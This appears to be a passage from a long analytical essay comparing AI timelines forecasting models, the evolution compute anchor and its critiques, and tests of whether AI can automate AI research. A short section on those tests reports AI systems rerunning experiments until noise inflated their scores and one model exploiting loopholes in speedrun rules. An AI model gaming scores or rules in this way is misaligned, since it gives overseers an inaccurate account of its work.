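The bug supports the case for publication, since titotal found it by running public code. The Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for their criticism. The bug gives less support to the way the Project presented its results. A correction of more than two years, made within months, is large compared with the differences between the dates people were debating. Readers could have allowed for such errors if the published graphs had shown how far the date moved under other curves.

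### The AI Futures Model

The Project's next model, released in December 2025, forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model still extrapolates time horizons to set the requirement for this milestone, but it also has AI take over more coding tasks as effective compute grows, which speeds up research through the research equation. Later stages add research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and extend the forecast to superintelligence.

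With Lifland's median parameters, the superhuman coder now arrived in December 2031. The old time-horizon method, with the accelerating curve, had given January 2027. The Project traced the five-year difference to four changes:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | about 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |
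| Slower growth in compute and research staff | about 1 year |
| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labor | about 1 year |

Most of the delay came from better modeling rather than new data. For instance, the old model left out diminishing returns to research, so a lasting doubling of research speed doubled the growth rate of efficiency forever.

The new model has 33 parameters, and in the Project's basic sensitivity analysis, some mattered much more than others. The date of the automated coder depends most on how much harder or easier each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes, the present doubling time, and the time horizon an automated coder needs. The time from there to superintelligence depends heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves.

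The Project calls the first of these parameters the doubling difficulty growth factor, d. If d is 1, every doubling takes the same number of orders of magnitude of effective compute. At Lifland's median of 0.92, each doubling takes 8% fewer orders of magnitude than the one before. Kwa reports that changing d can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote the model, setting d to 1 delays the forecast arrival by only five years, to 2034.

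The effect of d varies because it depends on how many doublings remain. Suppose the 80% time horizon is half an hour today and first doubles in 5.5 months. Without faster research or slower compute growth, the wait in years would be:

| d | Requirement of one working year | Requirement of 125 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 1.00 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 1.05 | 7.3 | 13.9 |

Moving d from 0.92 to 1.05 adds less than four years with the shorter requirement and more than nine with the longer one. Forecasters have used requirements across most of this range, and there is little evidence to choose between them. Kwa doubts that a time horizon is a very meaningful measure for tasks lasting years, so he thinks d is impossible to determine precisely.

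d also interacts with compute growth. When Kwa raised d from 0.90 to 1.00, the time from automated coder to superintelligence grew from 2.7 years to more than four. The Project found that this happens mainly because a higher d delays the automated coder until years when compute grows more slowly. A sensitivity analysis of the first stage alone would not show this effect.

### How the authors revised it in 2026

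AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Because of new METR data, both shortened their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simplified calculation above, with d at 0.92, his shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about a year and the lower requirement by only two or three months.

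By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had become less willing to rely on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they prefer, on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

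Their simplest version has three inputs. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2x and the uplift of an automated coder at 20x, and assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. It has to rise from 1 to 19, or 4.2 doublings, which takes 21 months and gives a date in the spring of 2028. Changing one input at a time, using other figures in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gives:

| Input changed | Wait in months |
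|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 44 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Requirement of 32x | 25 |

The requirement now matters much less because its plausible values are close together. The main uncertainty is now present uplift, which researchers can at least study today. The 4x figure comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. The 1.04x figure comes from the low end of a METR study that probably understated the effect, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

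Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him almost the same date. This agreement is only modest support for the date, because he chose the inputs for all three, and he and his co-authors acknowledge that they may have leaned toward values that confirmed their views. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model too confident. With his parameters, it gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he lowered that to 60%. All three forecasts assume that companies advance as fast as they technically can, so the chance of a deliberate slowdown has to be accounted for separately.

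*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had reached about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, later revised to about 75%. At that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

METR's November estimate for Anthropic then overtook these figures. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the AI-driven part of the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, but now all of them thought it likely in 2027. This shows that a single measurement of research speed can now move the forecast as much as a year of remodeling did. It does not vindicate the 2025 model, whose early date was due in large part to a bug and to leaving out diminishing returns.

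### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa thought the AI Futures Model was hard to understand and far too sensitive to time horizons. His replacement, which took about 15 hours to build and write up, leaves them out. It forecasts the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, using two equations:

S' = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

ln(f/(1 − f)) = v × ln(C × S/E)

S is algorithmic efficiency, L is human labor, C is compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The first equation is a version of the research equation, with α and ζ as the returns to labor and compute. People work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so their effort on each one rises as 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks AI does. Effort per remaining task doubles when AI does half the tasks and is a hundred times higher when it does 99%. In the second equation, v determines how quickly automation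 increases with effective compute. Moving from 50% to 73% automation takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute.

Kwa assumed that in January 2026 algorithmic efficiency was growing 5x a year and compute 2.6x, with compute growth slowing after 2029. He also assumed that AI could already do 25% to 50% of the tasks. He let β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, range from 0.3 to 1, and 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2. He drew the inputs from triangular distributions, in which the probability rises from zero at the lowest value to a peak and falls back to zero at the highest. The median date for 99% automation was 2032.

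Kwa tested sensitivity by fixing one parameter at a time and drawing the others from their distributions, rather than holding them at central values. Diminishing returns (β) and the slowness of automation (1/v) had by far the largest effects. The division of research between labor and compute hardly mattered, because both grow quickly in the model.

The value of 1/v affects how much effective compute must grow to reach 99% automation. Going from 50% to 99% takes 3 orders of magnitude with 1/v at 1.5, while going from 25% to 99% takes 10.4 with 1/v at 4.2. At the initial growth rate of 13x a year, these increases would take 2.7 and 9.3 years, respectively. β determines how long that growth rate can last.

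### Must every reasonable model give a date before 2036?

Kwa concluded from experiments with this and similar models that "any reasonable timelines model" will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. In his sensitivity analysis, a β of 0.9 moves the median only to 2034, and slow automation moves it to 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6. He notes that later dates would need both changes.

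They do not need extreme values of both, however. Solving Kwa's equations with β at 0.8, 1/v at 3.5, a starting share of 35%, and α and ζ near the middle of their ranges gives 99% automation in about 2037. All of these values lie inside his limits. With β at 1, 1/v at 4.2, a starting share of 25% and the lowest total returns to research, the date moves to the mid-2040s. Compute keeps growing by more than 50% a year throughout. Such combinations are uncommon in his simulation, partly because he draws the inputs independently and triangular distributions put little probability near their limits.

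The AI Futures Model is another counterexample, since Kwa himself found settings that give a forecast of 2049. He considers the model's dependence on time horizons a flaw, but a forecaster could expect each doubling of the time horizon to be as hard as the last, or slightly harder, without being obviously unreasonable. In December 2025, Lifland's 80% interval for the arrival of the automated coder ran from 2027 to 2085.

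Whether the claim holds depends largely on what counts as a wall. Kwa's definition includes slower growth in compute and staff around 2030, no breakthroughs in architecture, and no new way to spend resources usefully. His central case already includes that slower growth. If any long period of slower progress counts as a wall, the claim is true almost by definition.

A superhuman AI researcher is also a step beyond 99% automation. In Kwa's model, people always keep some of the work, whereas the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher would make human researchers obsolete. The last 1% might contain the hardest tasks, but Kwa left out superhuman research taste, which could make progress much faster.

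The claim holds up better as a statement about the most likely date. Suppose the share f of research tasks that AI could do was 20% at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, when it would correspond to an uplift of 1.6x. If ln(f/(1 − f)) keeps rising at that pace, f reaches 99% in late 2031. METR's later findings at Anthropic also favor an early date. A median before 2036 is therefore reasonable, but Kwa's model does not justify treating later dates as possible only if progress stops.

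Kwa's model agrees with the AI Futures Model, but this is weak confirmation because he took many of his ranges from other forecasters' models and from asking around. He would like to backtest his model but doubts that anyone can, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

### Compute levels, time horizons and automated tasks

| Model | How it states the requirement | Most influential assumptions tested | Effect on the date |
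|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach | Compute needed to imitate a scientist's writing | Human slowdown factor and threshold | 2033 to 2076, or to 2057 |
| *AI 2027* | Time horizon | Shape of the curve and speed-up from AI | Four years later without the speed-up |
| AI Futures Model | Time horizon, until August 2026 | Change in difficulty of each doubling | 2028 to 2049 |
| Kwa's model | Share of research tasks automated | Diminishing returns and slowness of automation | 2032 to 2034 or 2036 |

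The ranges are not directly comparable, because each tester chose how far to move the inputs and none published a full variance decomposition. Kwa's results look the most stable partly because his inputs have narrow ranges with hard limits.

Which errors matter most depends on how the forecaster states the requirement. If it is a compute level, a wrong guess about the judge moves the target by many orders of magnitude but doesn't change how fast the supply of compute grows. If it is a time horizon, the forecaster has to extend a curve far beyond the data, so the curve's shape can matter more than the target. If it is a share of tasks, the target is clearer and the extrapolation is shorter, and the main questions are how quickly capability turns into automation and how quickly research gets harder.

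Those questions are also easier to investigate. Kwa suggests repeating uplift studies over time, or giving older models the tasks that people now hand to newer ones. The starting point also needs more research. In his model, an uplift of 1.04x means AI does 4% of the work, and an uplift of 4x means it does 75%. With Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, the difference between those two estimates shifts the date of the automated coder by 31 months.

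## Is the search for a capable algorithm bounded?

Anyone who estimates a compute requirement assumes that once developers have enough compute, somebody will find an algorithm that can use it. Cotra stated this assumption openly. She thought researchers could probably get a transformative model "within a few years of trying" by combining the architectures and algorithms of 2020 with some amount of compute between that of a human lifetime and that of evolution. She added that her forecasting model would be of little use to anyone who gave this a small probability.

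The later models make a similar assumption less visibly. A forecaster who extends a trend in time horizons or algorithmic efficiency assumes researchers will keep finding new methods about as easily as before. In either case, the forecaster needs a reason to think the search will succeed at an affordable cost.

### The evolution anchor

One reason is that a search of this kind has already succeeded, since natural selection produced human intelligence. Cotra's evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation that animal nervous systems performed along the way. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, give her calculation:

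10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

The 10^16 seconds are roughly the billion years since the first neurons, 10^21 is the average number of animals alive at any time, and 10^4 FLOP per second is about what a nematode worm's nervous system performs. Multiplying these inputs gives 10^41 FLOP, though some later discussions put the anchor at 10^43. The inputs are all rough guesses, so this 100-fold difference is well within the uncertainty.

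If human search methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, 10^41 FLOP should be enough to find a system as intelligent as a person. Cotra therefore treated this evolution anchor as a soft upper limit on the computation required. The argument can fail if evolution's search took more computation than nervous systems performed, if evolution was unusually lucky on Earth, or if people don't know how to set up a comparable search.

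### Lin's objection

Jennifer Lin raised this last possibility in a review of Cotra's report, written in April 2022. Her review makes two main points.

Lin first questions whether the architectures of the time would lead to general intelligence if developers just made them larger. A well-known theorem shows that a large enough feedforward network, in which information passes in one direction from input to output, can approximate practically any function. She argues that this is not evidence that training will find the right function. For example, a feedforward network trained to add numbers of a certain length does not learn to add longer ones, although a network that could would be simple to describe. In practice, she argues, these networks perform a flexible kind of regression and can't use memory as they compute.

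A reader objected that Lin had analyzed only feedforward networks, and that recurrent networks, an older design with memory, behave very differently. Lin agreed that she had no precise argument against other architectures. Reasoning models have since weakened this part of her case further, because they write out intermediate steps and read them back, which gives them a working memory that a single pass through the network lacks.

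Lin's other point is more general and has held up better. To rerun evolution on a computer, researchers would need a search space, which is a set of candidate designs. Nobody knows how to specify one that a computer can search efficiently and that contains a design capable of scaling to general intelligence. The architectures that evolution explored differ from the artificial ones of 2020 in ways that are hard even to list. She notes that brains mix feedforward and feedback connections, update their state by more complicated rules than artificial networks do, and change their own structure during an animal's life.

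If researchers define the search space too narrowly, it may leave out every design that works, but if they make it broad enough to avoid that risk, the search may never finish. Lin suggested defining a space large enough to include the brains that evolution produced, then calculating how much computation various search methods would need to search it. The computation needed to try every design in turn would give an upper limit. Ahuja and Schmidt did not quantify Lin's objection because they lacked the expertise to estimate the size of such a space.

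### Does history make a missing ingredient unlikely?

One reader of the review thought the disagreement came from different starting intuitions. By this reader's account, Lin gave about a 50% chance, and Cotra about 10%, that the brain relies on a special architecture that is outside current algorithms and that even 10^44 FLOP of simulated evolution would miss. The reader thought even 5% was generous, given the history of AI and what is known about the brain. Lin accepted the reader's description and replied that this probability may matter more to a forecast than everything else in it.

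Cotra's published probabilities show how much it matters. Her model set aside 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were too low. Changing only that figure gives:

| Chance that no anchor is high enough | Transformative AI by 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 82% |
| 10% | 47% | 78% |
| 50% | 26% | 43% |

With Lin's 50%, the model has no median date before 2100. She could imagine a more efficient paradigm replacing deep learning, but thought the necessary breakthroughs might take much more than 30 years, so her 50% doesn't mean she expected AI to fail half the time. Calculations of compute are little help in predicting when somebody will make those breakthroughs.

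The reader's appeal to history is fair, but it is stronger evidence that researchers can find missing mechanisms than that none are missing. Neural networks have repeatedly learned to do things that critics thought would need a new mechanism, partly because researchers kept supplying new mechanisms. One of these, the Transformer, had not yet been invented in 2016, and a forecaster who extrapolated from that year's networks would have implicitly assumed that somebody would invent it.

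### What a search costs

The cost of a search can be written as

search cost = candidates tried × cost of testing each

In a blind search, a failed candidate provides no information about which one to try next. If a share f of the candidates works, the search needs about 1/f attempts on average. If a design works only when k yes-or-no choices are all right, f is 1/2^k, and each additional choice doubles the average number of attempts. With twenty choices, the search needs about a million attempts. If compute supply grows 10x a year, it takes six years to grow by that factor.

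Much also depends on the cost of each test. This table compares an experiment of 10^20 FLOP with a full training run the size of Grok 4's:

| Unknown yes-or-no choices | Candidates | Cost with small tests (FLOP) | Cost with full-scale tests (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^3 | 10^23 | 5 × 10^29 |
| 20 | 10^6 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^32 |
| 50 | 10^15 | 10^35 | 6 × 10^41 |
| 70 | 10^21 | 10^41 | 6 × 10^47 |

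Blind search would use up evolution's entire budget on about 70 choices with small tests, or fewer than 50 with full-scale tests. Modern training recipes involve far more choices, so researchers can't have found them blindly. In these terms, Lin's dilemma is that f is zero if the search space is too narrow and could be astronomically small if the space is broad enough.

Evolution didn't search blindly either. If the average animal lived for 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, Cotra's figures imply that evolution tested some 10^31 animals at 10^10 FLOP each. Blind search with that many candidates could settle only about 100 yes-or-no choices. *why is neuron count of human brain relevant to ai timelines* puts the information that evolution encoded in the human genome at less than 100 megabytes, or up to 800 million yes-or-no choices. Evolution could get so far only because many genomes would have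 worked and small improvements helped an animal survive before the whole design was in place.

### Why researchers do better than blind search

When choices can be tested separately, the number of tests adds up instead of multiplying. Testing 20 independent two-option choices takes one baseline and 20 variations, or 21 tests instead of about a million. If the choices come in four groups of five, and each group works only as a whole, the search takes 4 × 2^5, or 128 tests. It takes many more tests when a design's parts are useless until nearly all of them are present.

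The same is true of designs that work only at large scale, because small experiments would reject them. For example, small experiments would have understated the Transformer's value if its advantage over older networks does grow with scale.

Gradients make the largest difference. Testing a random change to a network gives only the new score. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, even in a model with a trillion parameters, and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. It works only for quantities that can change smoothly, so researchers can use it to adjust a network's parameters but not to choose what kind of network to build. Still, it leaves them with much less to find. They need a design that can learn, whereas evolution also had to find many instincts and reflexes one mutation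 at a time.

Researchers can also reuse any discovery immediately. Genes spread only through reproduction, and *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives a formula for how long this takes:

generations = 2 ln(N)/s

A gene that gives its carriers 3% more offspring needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. A developer, by contrast, can put a 3% improvement into every later model at once, and competitors can copy it from a published paper.

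Human insight reduces the number of designs worth trying. If researchers guess each of 20 choices correctly 90% of the time, about one complete design in eight will work. If they are right 70% of the time, they need about 1,250 attempts, and if they choose by coin flip, they need about a million. Small differences in judgment can therefore change the compute needed by several orders of magnitude. But insight helps only with options that someone has thought of, so it doesn't remove Lin's problem of an incomplete search space.

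*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* predicts that people will design the main learning algorithm and leave its adjustable settings to automated search. On that view, nobody will need to rerun evolution. The effort required for the remaining search then depends on how many good ideas people have, which is harder to express in FLOP.

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) was a partial test of automated search over whole algorithms. Google researchers started from empty programs, changed them at random and kept the best performers. The search rediscovered neural networks trained by gradient descent, even though working programs made up a tiny part of the space. In their Google Research announcement, they compare this to building a house from bricks instead of prefabricated rooms, which allows more designs but makes good ones harder to find. The experiment shows that a broad space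 can sometimes be searched, but the researchers knew that a solution existed, and the search recovered a method people had used for decades.

### How far do the other objections move the anchor?

Ahuja and Schmidt collected most of the published criticisms of the evolution anchor and estimated how far each would move it:

| Objection or alternative | Proposed by | Resulting anchor |
|---|---|---|
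| Add a simple simulated environment | Nuño Sempere | still 10^41 FLOP |
| Simulate living things and their surroundings atom by atom | Meandering Moose | 10^60 FLOP |
| Count all the computation Earth's energy could support | Ege Erdil | 10^45 FLOP |
| The same, at the efficiency of a human brain or body | Ahuja and Schmidt | 6 × 10^40 or 2 × 10^40 FLOP |
| Allow for observer selection | Ege Erdil | 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP |
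| Specify the space of architectures | Jennifer Lin | higher, by an unknown amount |
| Evolution searches inefficiently | Marius Hobbhahn | lower, by an unknown amount |

Cotra counted only the computation done by nervous systems, but simulating evolution would also require simulating an environment. Sempere considered the computing power needed to run Minecraft, about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, and a detailed simulation of the atmosphere, about 4 × 10^13 FLOP per second. Running the necessary hardware for a billion years would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, at most a few trillionths of the anchor.

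This is too reassuring, because one Minecraft world could not hold 10^21 animals. A reader of Sempere's essay considered a more demanding case. The nervous systems in Cotra's estimate use 10^25 FLOP per simulated second. Adding 4 × 10^24 for the environment would hardly change the total, and would give every 10-by-10-meter square of Earth's surface about as much computing power as a high-end graphics card. But if every worm needed its own graphics card, the anchor would rise by about seven orders of magnitude. The size of the anchor therefore depends on how detailed the environment must be for intelligence to evolve. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on that question without making progress.

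Another participant in the discussion pointed out that better machine-learning algorithms may do little to reduce the compute needed to simulate a world. If so, forecasters can't apply the usual gains in algorithmic efficiency to the whole anchor.

Meandering Moose, a pseudonymous blogger, reached a much higher estimate of 10^60 FLOP by multiplying 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms each, a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, and 10^16 seconds. This assumes one FLOP per atom per second, which is probably far too low for a real molecular simulation. It also assumes that every atom mattered, which is even less plausible. A rerun of evolution would only have to preserve whatever selection acted on, and most molecular detail had no effect on that.

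Erdil, a forecaster, calculated how much computation Earth's energy supply could support. Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, and at 3 kelvin the supply would be enough for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then subtracted 2 to 3 orders of magnitude because a FLOP takes many erasures, 4 to 5 because physical systems are far less efficient than Landauer's principle allows, 2 to 3 because most of the energy does not go into evolution, and 2 because Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin rather than 3.

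These corrections total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, so a billion years gives 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP. Erdil settled on 10^45. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of the human brain, which gives 6 × 10^40, or of the whole human body, which gives 2 × 10^40. They prefer 2 × 10^40 as an upper limit. That is too low if nervous systems really performed 10^41 FLOP, but a factor of five is small for numbers this rough.

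Calculations of this kind put an upper limit on how much computing evolution could have done. Imitating evolution could take more than that, because simulating a physical process can use more energy than the process itself.

We could only have evolved on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so our existence doesn't show that it usually does. If evolution had to pass through several very unlikely steps, most searches as large as evolution's would fail. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss this observer selection effect in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*

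To estimate the correction, Erdil used a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which a civilization that spreads through space arises on about one planet in 10^20. Making up for those odds takes far less than 20 orders of magnitude more compute, because running evolution for longer on one planet is much more effective than starting again on others. If success requires n unlikely steps, the chance of completing them all in a short time t grows roughly as t^n. With six steps, Hanson's estimate, a run about 10^(20/6), or 2,000, times as long would make up for odds of one in 10^20. With three steps, the run would have to be about five million times as long, which is close to Erdil's conclusion that the correction is no more than about six orders of magnitude.

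Erdil also gives a reason to make no correction. In Hanson's model, the unlikely steps are spaced roughly evenly through Earth's history, which puts the last one around 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in the past 10 million years, none of them was an unlikely step. But 300 million years ago is well within the billion years that the anchor covers, so the argument works only if nothing that happened to brains before then was both unlikely and necessary.

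Evolution was an inefficient search for intelligence, because natural selection wasn't directed at producing it and lacked the gradients, copying and insight that researchers have. Hobbhahn therefore reduced the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%. This inefficiency is the best reason to think that 10^41 FLOP is too high, and it probably outweighs the extra compute needed to simulate the environment. It doesn't answer Lin's objection, however, because even an efficient search fails if the space contains no solution.

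### Does such a high bound constrain a forecast?

At the 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar that an Nvidia H800 delivers, 10^41 FLOP would cost about 2 × 10^23 dollars, or around two billion years of today's world output. Compute growth would eventually make it affordable, but the date depends entirely on how long the growth lasts. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, the waits are:

| Bound (FLOP) | Gap (OOM) | Years at 5x a year | Years at 1.5x a year |
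|---|---|---|---|
| 10^41 | 14.3 | 20 | 81 |
| 10^45 | 18.3 | 26 | 104 |
| 10^47 | 20.3 | 29 | 115 |
| 10^60 | 33.3 | 48 | 189 |

The 5x rate is today's growth in training compute, and spending can't rise fast enough to sustain it for 20 years. The 1.5x rate is roughly what better chips would provide if spending stayed flat. At that rate, even the original anchor would not be reached until the next century. Better algorithms could shorten these waits, but nobody knows how much they would reduce the compute needed for a search like evolution's.

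The bound could still affect a forecast indirectly. In an online debate about Cotra's report, one participant argued that someone who knows only that the compute requirement lies between today's level and an upper limit should spread the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in that range. If the limit is 20 orders of magnitude away, each order of magnitude gets 5%. Moving the limit to 40 orders of magnitude away only halves this to 2.5%.

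An opponent replied that a limit on brute-force evolution does not apply to neural networks, which might stop improving long before they reach general intelligence. The opponent's logic is right, because the evolution anchor bounds only the compute needed for one particular search. Anyone who forecasts progress from scaling up neural networks also needs a reason to think that these networks will work. Spreading the probability evenly is reasonable when forecasters know nothing else, but they now have years of direct evidence about what larger networks can do.

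For most forecasts, the size of the anchor hardly matters. A defender of Cotra's report noted that adding six orders of magnitude to the anchor barely changes the output of her spreadsheet. The size matters more to people who doubt that current methods will work but still expect transformative AI this century because of the anchor. A few extra orders of magnitude could push their forecasts back by decades, and Lin's objection removes the guarantee altogether.

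### How far have existing architectures come?

When Lin wrote her review, she could reasonably doubt that networks like those of 2020 would ever do original intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues now list examples of such work by AI, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The training of these systems has improved in many ways since 2020, but nearly all current language models are still Transformers.

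The more surprising these results would be if an essential ingredient were missing, the more they should lower Lin's 50%. If they are three times as likely without a missing ingredient as with one, 50% falls to 25%. They would have to be 19 times as likely for it to fall to the reader's 5%. The progress is strong evidence that mathematics and programming need no unknown architecture, but weaker evidence about abilities that AI companies find hard to test and train for, such as judging which research question is worth years of work.

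Genewein and colleagues attribute most past efficiency gains to many small changes, and less to breakthroughs such as the Transformer. If they are right, the search has needed few resources, because researchers could test most improvements one by one. The study of LSTMs and Transformers described earlier suggests that a few large steps provided most of the gain, in which case past progress depended more on rare discoveries. About three such steps occurred between 2012 and 2024, counting the Transformer, Chinchilla scaling and reasoning models. If they keep arriving at random at that rate, there is a 22% chance of none in the next six years, a risk that a smooth trend in algorithmic efficiency does not show.

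### Can AI systems take over the search?

AI could make the search easier by running more experiments or by choosing better ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a direct test of whether AI can yet invent new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and a strong existing method for post-training, and asked them to invent a better one without internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the SDPO paper.

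On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for the slowdown and excluded improvements from rerunning the experiment, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both systems repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both wrote in their transcripts that this would inflate the results. Any search that picks the best of many noisy scores has this problem. The best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Reliable tests need repeated measurements and an honest record of the failures, so each candidate takes more work to test. People had to check all the systems' work, so adding AI researchers would not have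 proportionally reduced the effort the search required.

Newer systems that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better but still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Even systems that probably knew which candidate works therefore had trouble implementing it, a difficulty that the search formula includes only as part of testing.

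The test covers one invention in one area of training, so it can't show how often AI would succeed elsewhere, but other experiments support the same conclusion. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other systems, but none of the agents found a fundamentally new method. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 achieved the best result yet in a similar contest to train an image classifier quickly, and that it was also the best at exploiting loopholes in the rules.

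Both speedruns have a clear score and cheap experiments, so they are close to ideal for automated search. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* names creativity and judgment as current weaknesses and suggests that targeted training might overcome them. Owen and Bye think recent systems score far better on their test than systems from a year ago would have, so progress could be fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest evaluations, which also show rapid gains in the abilities that AI research requires, though these are becoming harder to measure.

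METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before is compatible with the failures in Epoch AI's test. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and AI can speed that up by writing code and running experiments that people have chosen. For now, the evidence supports a forecast in which AI reduces the work each test takes, so researchers can try more candidates. For AI to find the missing ingredients as well, it would have to be able to invent something like SDPO without having seen it. Epoch AI plans to repeat its test with more inventions.

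## Can algorithmic efficiency keep rising without limit?

Growth in algorithmic efficiency could end in two ways, whether people or AI systems search for the improvements. Improvements could run out, because reaching a given level of performance must take some minimum amount of computation. Or better methods could still exist but take so much research to find that progress nearly stops. At 3x a year, algorithmic improvements supply almost half of the growth in effective compute (in orders of magnitude), so long-range forecasts depend on whether either of these happens.

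A model has to treat a ceiling on algorithmic efficiency differently from ideas becoming harder to find. A ceiling limits the total gain however much research anyone does, but without one, the gain depends on how fast research grows.

### Research as repeated draws

In a 1997 model by the economist Samuel Kortum, each research attempt is a random draw from a distribution of possible ideas, and producers use only the best idea found so far. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, works out how good that idea will be. After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. The best idea is therefore typically about as good as the top one in K of all possible ideas. How good that is depends on the upper tail of the distribution:

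| Draws | Bounded (uniform from 0 to 10) | Exponential tail (mean of 1) | Power-law tail (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.99 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 1 million | 9.99999 | 13.8 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 9.99999999 | 20.7 | 31,600 |

With the bounded distribution, the best idea approaches a ceiling, and each tenfold increase in draws closes nine tenths of the remaining distance. With the exponential tail, it grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. With the power-law (Pareto) tail, it grows as K^(1/β), where K is the number of draws, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by the same factor. A larger β means a thinner tail, with fewer outstanding ideas.

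The last two rows suggest how much a thousandfold increase in research by AI systems would help. The best idea becomes 32 times better with the power-law tail and 1.5 times better with the exponential tail, but hardly improves near a ceiling.

The power-law case leads to the same research equation that forecasters use. If S = K^(1/β) and researchers make a fixed number of draws a year, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(−β). Past data fit this case fairly well. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which is consistent with a β of 1. An exponential tail fits badly, because tripling the best value requires cubing the number of draws. A field that had made a thousand draws would need a billion by the next year and 10^27 by the year after. The power-law fit does not rule out a ceiling, because a bounded distribution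 can look like a power law far below its ceiling.

Only the size of breakthroughs, not their number, indicates how close algorithmic efficiency is to its ceiling. The Kth experiment has a 1/K chance of setting a record, whatever distribution the results are drawn from. So if the number of experiments grows exponentially, records will keep coming at a steady rate, even when each is a tiny improvement.

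### Recombining old ideas

In a 1998 model by Martin Weitzman, new ideas are combinations of old ones. The number of combinations grows so fast that progress is limited only by how many of them people can process. Paul Romer had made a similar point about a child's chemistry set, which allows more mixtures than there are atoms in the universe. Jones reports that George Akerlof, hearing such calculations at a seminar, asked whether most of the combinations weren't worthless, like "chicken ice cream".

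Jones combines Weitzman's idea with Kortum's. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes, and each new ingredient doubles that number. If the distribution of recipe values has an exponential tail, each doubling adds a fixed amount to the value of the best recipe. If N grows by a steady percentage each year, so does that value. Exponential growth therefore doesn't require a power-law tail, provided that researchers learn the value of every recipe their ingredients allow.

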